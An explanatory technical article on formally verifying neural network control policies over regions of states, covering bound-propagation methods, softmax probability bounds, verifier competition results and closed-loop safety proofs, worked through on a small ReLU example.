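# Verifying neural network policies over regions of the state space

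## What does it mean to verify a policy on a region of states?

A policy maps each state of a system to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the policy is usually a neural network, and researchers have trained such networks for driving, robotics and healthcare. Verifying a policy means proving that it never brings the system into an unsafe state, or does so only with a probability below a stated limit. The states usually form a continuum, so the proof has to cover sets of states rather than individual ones. Such a set is called a region, or abstract state, and much of the work is determining which actions the network can choose anywhere inside it.

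### States, actions and scores

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic model. A state s is a list of real numbers, for instance a position and a speed. Time moves in steps, and at each step the policy picks one of finitely many actions. An environment model E, which is a set of equations or rules, then gives the next state:

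s(t+1) = E(s(t), a(t))

A run is the resulting sequence of states. It begins in an initial state, and a safe run never enters a failure state.

The network itself does not output an action. It outputs a number for each action, the action score. In some networks the score is a Q-value, an estimate of the reward that will follow if the agent takes the action; in others it is a logit, a raw number that means something only in comparison with the other logits. A final rule turns the scores into a choice. The simplest rule takes the action with the highest score. (A few systems flip the sign and take the lowest.) The alternative is to pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities, and to draw an action at random:

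P(a) = exp(score(a)) / sum of exp(score(b)) over all actions b

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the most probable action is also the one with the highest score. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, treat picking that action as the normal case. Bacci and Parker mention that sampling can be useful in adversarial environments, where a predictable agent is at a disadvantage, and in situations where a random choice breaks a symmetry.

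### A policy small enough to check by hand

A very small network is enough to show most of the calculations in this field. Its state is a single number x. It has two hidden units, both built from the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x - 1)
- score(left) = h1 - h2
- score(right) = 0.5

The policy takes the action with the higher score, and it chooses left if the scores are tied. Left subtracts 0.5 from x and right adds 0.5. Every state with x above 2 is unsafe.

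| x | h1 | h2 | score(left) | action | next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | -0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | right | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | left (tie) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | left | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | left | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | left | 1.5 |

When x is negative, both hidden units output 0, so score(left) is 0. Between 0 and 1, only h1 is active and score(left) equals x. Above 1, the growth of h2 cancels the growth of h1, so score(left) stays at 1. The policy therefore goes left exactly when x is at least 0.5. A run that starts at 1.5 visits 1, 0.5 and 0, then alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever.

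Whether a policy is safe depends on the rule for choosing an action from the network's scores, as well as on the network itself. At x = 2 the scores are 1 for left and 0.5 for right. Under the highest-score rule, the agent always moves left, to 1.5. If it instead samples from the softmax of the scores, it moves left with probability of about 0.62 and right with probability of about 0.38, and moving right takes it to 2.5, which is unsafe. A proof about one rule therefore does not carry over to the other. The example uses the highest-score rule except where sampling is the subject.

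### Why testing single states proves nothing about the rest

Anyone can run the little network on a grid of points. Suppose a tester tries every multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 2 and finds that no step leads above 2. Now add one term to the left score:

-1000 × [ReLU(x - 1.904) - 2 ReLU(x - 1.905) + ReLU(x - 1.906)]

The term is 0 except between 1.904 and 1.906, where it lowers the left score. At x = 1.905 the left score drops from 1 to 0, so the policy goes right and the state jumps to 2.405. The tester's grid contains 1.90 and 1.91 but no point between them, so the safe and unsafe networks produce identical test results. A finer grid would detect this dip but could still miss a narrower one.

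In practice, a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, but Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that there are still far too many to test them all.

Random simulation can miss unsafe behavior in real designs too. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its designers compressed a large table of rules into 45 small networks that issue turn advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated random encounters with this early version in batches of 1.5 million. When the vertical gap between the aircraft was changing, one hundred batches produced about seven near mid-air collisions in total, and at least nine in ten batches produced none. In the unsafe runs, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second. A search over sets of states,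 working backwards from the collisions, found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second. Someone with only the simulation results might well have concluded that fast aircraft were in no danger.

Trying every input can amount to a proof if there are few inputs. Bak and Tran reduce the number of inputs by rounding the state to a coarse grid before it reaches the network, then run the network on each relevant grid value. Their proof holds for the system with the rounding step included, but not automatically for the original system.

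### One step or the whole loop

Claims about a policy come in two kinds, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to misread a result in this literature.

A one-step claim concerns a single decision and has the form "no state in this region gets action A". In the running example, one such claim is that the policy never picks "right" in a state between 1 and 2. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The region contains every sensor reading close to the nominal one, to allow for noise, and the claim is that the network never picks "forward" there. Because the claim doesn't depend on where the robot goes next, an off-the-shelf verification tool for neural networks can check it using only the network and the region, without a model of the environment.

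A closed-loop claim is about whole runs, and states that no run from these starting states reaches an unsafe state. In the example, one might claim that no run starting between 0 and 1 ever gets above 2. The verifier needs a model of the environment as well as the network, because each action changes the state from which the network chooses its next action. The claim must also specify a horizon, the number of steps it covers, which may be finite or unlimited. If the policy samples its actions, the claim is usually a bound on the probability of failure. Bacci and Parker, for example, ask whether the probability of failure within k steps stays below a chosen threshold from every initial state.

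One-step claims and claims about runs do not imply each other. Suppose a steady wind adds 0.6 to x at every step of the running example. The network has not changed, so every one-step claim that was true of it still holds. But left now moves the state up by 0.1, so a run from 1.5 reaches 2.1 in six steps even though the policy chooses left every time. Conversely, the notched network violates the one-step claim that the policy never chooses right between 1 and 2, but without the wind, a run from 1 never comes near the notch, because it goes to 0.5, then 0, then back to 0.5.

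Much of the early work on the ACAS Xu networks checked one-step properties, such as that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran object that a system can satisfy such properties and still be unsafe, because safety depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the network advises a few seconds later. In one of the near-collisions they found, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system commanded a turn that brought it back in. They had assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line, so neither sensor noise nor pilot delay caused the near-collision.

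Verification tools are still strongest at one-step checking. Marzari and colleagues describe it as the most mature part of the field and note that closed-loop verification lacks even standard benchmarks. A one-step result can be useful on its own if the action in question is bad regardless of what follows. More often, it is one part of a closed-loop proof, which chains many such results together using a model of the environment.

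### Regions, over-approximations and false alarms

Ideally, a verifier would compute the exact set of outputs that the network can produce over a region. This often takes too much computation, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is easier to describe. It includes every output the network can produce there and possibly some that it cannot. Over-approximating the network gives a policy abstraction. For each region, this contains either bounds on the scores or probabilities of the actions, or just the set of actions the policy may take there. The environment can be over-approximated too, by a rule that maps a region and an action to a new region. Bacci and Parker require this new region to contain the true next state of every state in the old one.

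Suppose such a calculation encloses all the states that a run of the example can reach within ten steps in the interval from -0.5 to 1.8. Nothing in the interval is above 2, so the system is safe for ten steps, even if the interval also includes states that no run reaches. If the interval instead runs from -0.5 to 2.3, it includes unsafe states, but the part above 2 may consist entirely of states that no run reaches. An over-approximation can therefore prove safety, but its overlap with the unsafe set does not by itself prove danger. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts abstraction with testing, which can miss errors because it examines only a subset of the possible executions. Abstraction covers a superset, so it can report errors that no execution produces.

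The one exception is when the enclosure lies wholly inside the unsafe set. Every real behaviour then lies there too, which proves a violation. Marzari and colleagues use this test in their definition of reachability-based verification, but they state it as an "if and only if". That is too strong, because a region with one bad state among many good ones also violates the property, even though its enclosure will not fit inside the unsafe set.

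A false alarm, or spurious counterexample, is a reported violation that does not actually occur. The usual way to detect one is to run the real network on the suspicious input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the typical case, in which the verifier reports a violation at some input but the network's actual output there satisfies the specification. For a closed-loop claim, the check is to simulate the run. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the danger is real, at least in the model. If it does not, only that candidate is ruled out, and the rest of the region is still unverified. The verifier then has to refine the abstraction, for instance by splitting the region into smaller ones, and try again.

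A verification method is sound if, given its assumptions, it never declares an unsafe system safe. Over-approximation is sound provided that the enclosure contains everything. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case one way or the other. Papers use the related term "false positive" inconsistently. In *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, it means a certificate for a property that does not hold, which soundness rules out. In *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), a program analysis paper, it means a false alarm, which is the clearer term, and completeness rules it out.

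Completeness is impossible for ordinary software in general. Cousot explains that no automatic method can answer every question about every program, so every sound method must raise false alarms on some programs. A single pass through a ReLU network is simpler, because it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and ReLUs, with no open-ended loop. Complete methods exist for it, including mixed-integer linear programming, which treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. These methods can be slow, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A network that runs in a loop with an environment, with no limit on the number of steps, looks much more like an ordinary program.

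### From programs to policies in a loop

The ideas are older than deep learning. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave a general theory for analysing a program by executing it on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Twenty years later Graf and Saidi, in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, introduced what became known as predicate abstraction. They listed conditions on a program's variables, grouped its states into regions by which conditions hold, and used a theorem prover to work out which regions can follow which. Graf has since remarked that there were then no SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

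Researchers also used SMT solving to extend verification to neural networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver with special handling for ReLUs, and used it to check one-step properties of the ACAS Xu networks. From 2018 Gehr and others applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. According to Albarghouthi, this work began with plain intervals.

Researchers extended verification to closed loops almost immediately. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces this step to 2018 work by Xiang and colleagues, who enclosed a network's outputs in a box and passed the box to an existing tool for dynamical systems. These early combinations often accumulated so much error that their enclosures became very loose. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) lists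 several groups that had produced closed-loop proofs by the end of that year, using mixed-integer programming, methods for hybrid systems or reachability analysis. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues applied predicate abstraction to network policies for planning problems, and Bacci and Parker extended the region-based approach to policies that choose actions at random.

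## How can a trained network score actions for a whole region?

A trained network has fixed weights and takes one state at a time. To apply it to a region, a verifier goes through the same layers in the same order, but replaces each operation on numbers with an operation on sets of numbers. (Some researchers instead train networks that take a region as their input. The methods here work on an ordinary network that somebody has already trained.)

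A ReLU network uses only weighted sums and ReLUs. Weighted sums are easy to apply to a whole set because they stretch and shift it without bending it, but ReLUs are harder because each one bends the set whenever its input can be either negative or positive. The methods differ mainly in how much information they keep about how each unit depends on the state.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. Take a weighted sum with weights w(i), a constant b and inputs that lie between l(i) and u(i). The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower end and every input with a negative weight is at its upper end:

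lowest = b + sum of w(i) l(i) over positive weights + sum of w(i) u(i) over negative weights

Swapping l and u gives the highest value. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For the running example on the region [1, 2], the calculation is short:

- x is in [1, 2], so h1 is in [1, 2]
- x - 1 is in [0, 1], so h2 is in [0, 1]
- score(left) = h1 - h2 is in [1 - 1, 2 - 0] = [0, 2]

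The true value of score(left) is 1 everywhere in the region, but its interval makes either action seem possible because score(right) is 0.5. A score of 0 would need h1 = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h2 = 1, which happens only at x = 2. The two intervals leave out the fact that both units depend on the same x, so the subtraction combines values that never occur together.

Interval propagation uses each weight about twice, so it takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, or on the order of L n² operations for L layers of n units each. But each layer starts from intervals that the previous layer has already loosened, so the error tends to grow with depth.

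Cutting the region into pieces reduces the error. The same steps give a left score between 0.5 and 1.5 on both [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2]. The policy chooses left on a tie, so one cut is enough to prove that it always goes left. This works well with one state variable, but halving a region along each of d variables produces 2^d pieces.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation bounds each unit by linear functions of the state instead of constants. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a general version called CROWN, which covers ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan units. Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly (2019) uses the same kind of bounds and comes from abstract interpretation.

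Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. Either way the ReLU is stable, meaning that it acts as a single linear function on the whole region, and the method makes no error there. An unstable ReLU has l below 0 and u above 0, and two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l) / (u - l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1.

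Both ReLUs in the example are stable on [1, 2], with h1 = x and h2 = x - 1. The x cancels in the left score, x - (x - 1) = 1, and the bound is exact.

The region [0, 2] is more interesting. Here h1 is still equal to x, but the input of h2 runs from -1 to 1, so h2 lies between α(x - 1) and x/2. Because h2 has a minus sign in the left score, its upper line gives the lower bound on the score and its lower line gives the upper bound:

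x/2 ≤ score(left) ≤ x - α(x - 1)

Over [0, 2], the left side is at least 0 and the right side is at most 2 - α. Setting α = 0 gives an upper bound of 2, and setting α = 1 gives 1, which is the true maximum.

The choice of slope therefore strongly affects how tight the bounds are. CROWN generalises an older method, Fast-Lin, and the CROWN paper attributes its tighter bounds to choosing the lines separately for each unit. A later version, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the optimiser stops.

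For deeper networks the method works backwards. It starts from the score, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and replaces each unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the state variables remain. The largest value of the resulting linear function on a box is easy to compute, since each variable is at one end of its range. The lines require l and u for every hidden unit, which the method finds by running the same backward pass from each unit. This takes on the order of L² n³ operations in total, far more than interval propagation, but most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

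Even with the best slopes, the bound can be loose. On [-1, 2] both ReLUs are unstable, and the upper bound on the left score is 2(x + 1)/3 - α(x - 1). This equals 2α at x = -1 and 2 - α at x = 2. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is 2. The best choice, α = 2/3, gives 4/3, but the true maximum is 1. The gap remains because the method bounds each ReLU separately. Splitting the interval at x = 0 removes the gap, since the left score is 0 on all of [-1, 0] and the linear bounds are exact on [0, 2].

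### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope tracks dependence in another way, by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range from -1 to 1. The region [1, 2] becomes x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is one such variable. Then h1 = 1.5 + 0.5e and h2 = 0.5 + 0.5e, and the subtraction gives exactly 1 because the shared 0.5e term cancels.

An unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover the error. With slope λ = u/(u - l) and half-width μ = -λl/2, the output is

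h = λz + μ + μe', with e' between -1 and 1

On [0, 2] this gives score(left) = 0.75 + 0.5e - 0.25e', which ranges from 0 to 1.5. This range is tighter than the interval answer of -1 to 2 but looser than the best linear bounds. A zonotope encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, whereas linear relaxation can choose the slope of the lower line separately. Each unstable ReLU also adds a variable that every later layer must track, so the number of operations can reach the order of L² n³. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, both use zonotopes.

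A star set also writes the state and the units in terms of shared variables, but it adds linear inequalities that those variables must satisfy. With these inequalities, a star set can handle an unstable ReLU exactly by splitting in two. One star keeps the states where the ReLU's input is at least 0, and the other keeps the states where it is at most 0. The second ReLU splits the region [0, 2] at x = 1. The left score is x in the star where x ≤ 1 and 1 in the star where x ≥ 1, so its exact range is [0, 1]. The number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU. A version that needs less computation keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU in the triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line given earlier. It finds the range of a score by linear programming.

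Vanderbilt University's NNV uses these options in sequence. For the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, its developers set it to search for counterexamples by simulation, then try a loose star enclosure, a tighter one, and finally the exact method, stopping when it reached an answer or ran out of time.

### Exact ranges with MILP

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Bacci and Parker use it to bound the scores of a ReLU policy over a region. Each ReLU, with input z and output h, gets a variable d that is either 0 or 1, and two constraints:

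- 0 ≤ h - z ≤ Md
- 0 ≤ h ≤ M(1 - d)

If d = 0, the first constraint forces h = z and the second requires h to be at least 0, so the ReLU is active. If d = 1, the second constraint forces h = 0 and the first requires z to be at most 0, so the ReLU is inactive. This is called the big-M encoding because it uses a large constant, M, to make whichever limit does not apply too loose to have any effect. Linear inequalities define the region, so it can be any convex polyhedron, not just a box.

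The solver then minimises and maximises each score, which means solving 2k problems for k actions. For the left score, the minimum and maximum are both 1 on [1, 2], and they are 0 and 1 on [-1, 2].

Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes M as an upper bound on the possible values of neurons. M must also be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative input to any ReLU, because an inactive ReLU must satisfy -z ≤ M. On the region [-5, 2], for instance, no hidden unit in the example outputs more than 2. But if M is 2, the constraint on h2 becomes 1 - x ≤ 2, which excludes every state below -1. The solver would then compute ranges for only part of the region, and a proof based on them would be unsound. A very large M avoids this problem but tends to slow the solver, so a good approach is to compute l and u for each unit first and set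 M from them.

In the worst case, the solver has to consider all 2^m combinations of active and inactive states for m unstable ReLUs. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. But many combinations never occur. The two ReLUs in the example have four combinations, but only three are possible, because h2 cannot be active while h1 is inactive. That would require x to be both above 1 and below 0.

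For the three regions used so far, the methods give these ranges for score(left):

| Method | Order of cost | [1, 2] | [0, 2] | [-1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | L n² | 0 to 2 | -1 to 2 | -1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | L² n³ | 1 | 0 to 1.5 | -0.67 to 1.67 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | L² n³ per choice of slopes | 1 | 0 to 1 | -0.33 to 1.33 |
| MILP | up to 2^m cases | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

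The leading tools combine quickly computed bounds with splitting, a scheme called branch and bound. They bound the whole region first, and if those bounds don't settle the question, they split the problem and bound each part. A split can cut the region itself or fix one unstable ReLU as active in one branch and inactive in the other. PyRAT splits the inputs on smaller problems and the ReLUs on larger ReLU networks. The tool α,β-CROWN adds the constraint from each ReLU split to its linear bounds, so it can bound the branches without calling a linear programming solver. For smaller networks it also uses MILP, with bounds on the hidden units that α-CROWN has already tightened.

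### From scores to possible actions

Once a verifier has a range for each score, it can compare the ranges. If the lowest possible score for left is above the highest possible score for right, the policy never goes right in that region. But comparing separate ranges discards information, even when each range is exact.

Adding h1 to both scores of the running example shows this. The policy does not change, because every comparison between the scores has the same result as before. On [1, 2], the new left score is x + 1, which ranges from 2 to 3, and the new right score is x + 0.5, which ranges from 1.5 to 2.5. Both ranges are exact, but they overlap between 2 and 2.5, so comparing them cannot exclude right. However, the left score minus the right score is 0.5 at every state.

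The remedy is to bound the difference directly. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the difference of two scores is a weighted sum as well, and a verifier can treat it as one more output. With linear bounds or MILP, the shared terms cancel before the method looks for a maximum. Interval propagation benefits too if it subtracts the weights first, though it still loses any dependence between hidden units. The possible actions then follow from two rules:

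- The policy never takes action a in the region if, for some other action b, the highest value of score(a) - score(b) is below 0.
- The policy always takes action a if, for every other action b, the lowest value of score(a) - score(b) is above 0.

A verifier starts with all the actions and removes those that the first rule excludes. The remaining actions are the policy abstraction for the region. When two scores are equal, the verifier needs the tie rule. For example, on [0.5, 2] the left score minus the right score is never negative but is 0 at x = 0.5, so the policy always goes left only because it breaks ties in favour of left.

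With three or more actions, comparing actions in pairs can fail to exclude one that the network never chooses. The robot in the example from Marzari and colleagues can go forward, left or right, and the safety condition is that the larger of the left and right scores exceeds the forward score. Suppose in some region the left score is y, the right score is -y and the forward score is -0.1, with y between -1 and 1. The robot never goes forward, because either y or -y is at least 0. But neither left nor right scores higher than forward throughout the region, so the first rule does not exclude forward. Splitting the region at y = 0 fixes this. A single MILP query for a state where forward scores at least as high as both alternatives also works, because no such state exists.

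When the verifier can't tell whether the policy takes an action throughout a region, it can split the region further. Bacci illustrates this with a quantity that is negative where the policy takes the action and positive where it doesn't. If the quantity's upper bound over a piece of the region is below 0, the policy always takes the action in that piece. If the lower bound is above 0, it never does. If the bounds lie on either side of 0, the procedure splits the piece and tries again.

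In the running example, the policy switches from right to left at x = 0.5. Any piece with 0.5 in its interior actually contains states with different actions, so it stays undecided however small it is. The procedure therefore needs a minimum size at which it stops splitting and records both actions.

### From scores to probabilities

If the policy samples its action from a softmax, every action is possible everywhere, and the verifier needs a range for each probability instead. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(score(a)) gives a more convenient form:

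P(a) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(score(b) - score(a)) over all other actions b)

P(a) rises with the action's own score and falls as any other score rises. Let low and high stand for the ends of each score's range. Then

- P(a) is at most 1 / (1 + sum of exp(low(b) - high(a)))
- P(a) is at least 1 / (1 + sum of exp(high(b) - low(a)))

The upper bound on an action's probability combines that action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others, and the lower bound does the reverse. On [1, 2], the true probability of left is 1/(1 + exp(-0.5)), or about 0.62. The interval method gives a range of 0 to 2 for the left score, so it bounds the probability between 0.38 and 0.82.

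The printed version of this rule contains a mistake. The preprint of Bacci and Parker's paper and Bacci's thesis both give the upper bound as a softmax in which the action's own entry is correctly its highest score, but the entry for every other action is 1 minus its lowest score instead of the lowest score itself. This does not give a valid upper bound. Suppose a region has only two actions, with scores fixed at 0 and -5. The first action's true probability is 1/(1 + exp(-5)), or 0.993, but the printed rule replaces -5 with 1 - (-5) = 6 and gives an upper bound of 1/(1 + exp(6)), or 0.0025. Subtracting from 1 makes sense for the probabilities of two actions, but not for logits, which can be any size. The correct rule needs only the lower and upper logit bounds that Bacci and Parker already compute. The error in the printed formula is not evidence that their experimental results are wrong.

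In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the correct rule in terms of score differences. They note that low(b) - high(a) is always a valid lower bound on score(b) - score(a), but that a tighter one may be available. In the modified example, where both scores include h1, the exact separate ranges still give a probability between 0.38 and 0.82 for left. The score difference is constant, so bounding it directly gives a single value, 0.62. With only two actions, the probability depends only on the score difference, so an exact range for the difference gives an exact range for the probability. With more actions, the probability range can still be too wide, because the other actions may reach their lowest relative scores at different states.

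These bounds are constants, which is enough if verification only requires an interval for each action. Bacci and Parker use such intervals to build an interval MDP, a decision model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Constant bounds are less useful for a quantity that combines several probabilities, such as the average acceleration that a driving policy commands, because the worst cases for those probabilities may occur at different states.

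Wei and colleagues therefore derive bounds that vary with the scores. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so an optimiser can combine them with constraints on the rest of the network and with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.

Take two actions whose score difference lies between -2 and 2, and look at the midpoint, where both scores are equal and the true probability is 0.5. The formulas give the following bounds at that point:

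| Type of bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Linear, from earlier work | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Convex, from exponentials and a reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convex, from the logarithm of the softmax | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The linear upper bound is worse than the constant one here. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithm-based upper bound is always at least as tight as the other convex upper bound, for any number of actions. They prove the same for the lower bound only for two actions. With more actions there are exceptions, though their experiments suggest these are uncommon. They apply the bounds to the uncertainty estimates of ensembles of networks and to transformers. Transformers also have softmaxes in their middle layers, so constant bounds would lose information early in the calculation.

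### Which verifiers lead

Researchers compare one-step verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 main track was larger, with 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum total in 2026 was 2,400.

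| Tool | Main approach | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1982 | 1182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | mixture of methods, branch and bound | 2278.6 | 1947 | 1161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1586 | 1093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with abstraction | 1725.5 | 1639 | 998 | 94 |
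| NNV | star sets | 1149.5 | 1028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN came first, as it also did in the smaller extended track, and solved about 94% of the main-track problems. Ladner and colleagues conclude that linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound, remains the strongest approach, as it was in 2025. The runner-up is striking for another reason. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it finished less than 3% behind a verifier that builds on years of research. It combines nearly all the methods described above, including zonotopes, star sets, MILP and optimised slopes.

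SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each on the whole region without splitting it. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in only 17 benchmarks, but finding a bad input is still much easier than proving that none exists.

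A tool that scores well in the competition may not be the best one for policies. The benchmarks range from the ACAS Xu networks, with 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and neural network policies for control are usually much closer in size to the ACAS Xu networks. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on fully connected ReLU policies for ACAS Xu, an aircraft rejoining task, CartPole and LunarLander. Many tools performed about equally well on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of problems grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well. The comparison covered only one-step problems about sensor noise.

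Closed-loop analysis also has less time for each region. The competition allows about two minutes on average for each ACAS Xu problem. In one of the experiments in his thesis, Bacci built a model of roughly 160,000 regions for an inverted pendulum in about 50 minutes, which is less than two hundredths of a second per region. At that pace, an exact solver is practical only for the few regions where faster bounds are inconclusive.

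## How do scores for regions become a safety proof over many steps?

To follow a system over time, a verifier combines the policy abstraction, which gives the possible actions in each region, with an environment abstraction, which gives the states they lead to. Call the environment rule E#. For a region R and an action a, it must satisfy:

if s is in R, then E(s, a) is in E#(R, a)

In the running example, E# is exact because the action left turns the interval [l, u] into [l - 0.5, u - 0.5] and the action right turns it into [l + 0.5, u + 0.5]. When the equations are nonlinear, E# usually returns a larger region than necessary. E# also has to account for disturbances. If a gust can push the state by up to 0.1 in either direction, E# has to widen the interval by 0.1 at each end.

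Together, the two abstractions give transitions between regions. A region R leads to E#(R, a) for each action a that the policy may take in R. The verifier starts from the initial regions, follows the transitions and collects every region it reaches.

Some verifiers create new regions as they go. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) instead divides the state space into fixed cells beforehand and records a transition from each cell to every cell that overlaps its abstract successor. This enlarges the successor to whole cells at every step, but the verifier has to query the network only once per cell, however many steps it then follows. One example is the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. This example needed 341,523 cells. The network queries took 73 seconds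 with the faster of two verification tools, and following the transitions took a couple of seconds.

### The induction behind the proof

The claim is that every state of any real run s(0), s(1), s(2), ... lies in some region the verifier has reached.

- The first state, s(0), lies in an initial region, because the initial regions cover all the initial states.
- Suppose s(t) lies in a reached region R, and the policy picks action a there. The action set of R includes a, because it includes every action the policy takes anywhere in R. The next state therefore lies in E#(R, a), and the verifier has added that region, or cells that cover it, to its collection.

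By induction, the whole run stays inside the reached regions. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the run is safe.

The argument depends on four conditions:

- The initial regions cover every initial state.
- Each region's action set includes every action the policy takes anywhere in the region.
- Each abstract successor encloses every possible next state, and on a grid the recorded cells cover that successor.
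- The verifier marks a region as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.

Sampling can easily break the condition on actions. Julian and Kochenderfer tried 100 random states in each mountain car cell and found 344,126 combinations of a cell and an action. ReluVal, a complete verification tool, found 344,127. One missing action is enough to invalidate the proof, because a real run may pass through that cell and take that action. Extra actions do less harm. Reluplex reported three that occur only just outside the cells in question, and these could at worst have caused a false alarm.

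A verifier may also need to add initial states after the first step. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, another aircraft may enter the monitored range of altitudes partway through an encounter, so the verifier adds the cells at the top and bottom of that range again at every step. A verifier must not use a typical point to decide whether a region is unsafe. The midpoint of [1.5, 2.5] is 2, which is safe in the running example, but every state in the upper half of the region is unsafe.

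### From a false alarm to a proof for all time

Suppose runs of the example start anywhere in [1, 2]. Interval propagation is too loose to rule out either action there. Moving left leads to [0.5, 1.5], and moving right leads to [1.5, 2.5], which contains unsafe states. The verifier therefore raises a false alarm after one step, even though the policy never moves right in [1, 2]. Linear bounds or MILP can rule out moving right, which leaves [0.5, 1.5] as the only successor.

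A better choice of cells gives a proof that covers every future step. Cut [0, 2] at the point where the policy switches:

- On [0, 0.5), the left score is below 0.5, so the policy goes right. This leads to [0.5, 1).
- On [0.5, 2], linear bounds show that the left score is at least (x + 1)/3, which is at least 0.5. The policy breaks ties in favour of left, so it always goes left. This leads to [0, 1.5].

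Both successors lie inside [0, 2]. A run that starts in [0, 2] is therefore still there after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. A set with this property is called an invariant. To prove safety for all time, an invariant must also contain every initial state and no unsafe state. The set of all states, for example, is an invariant of any system, but it can't prove safety because it includes the unsafe states.

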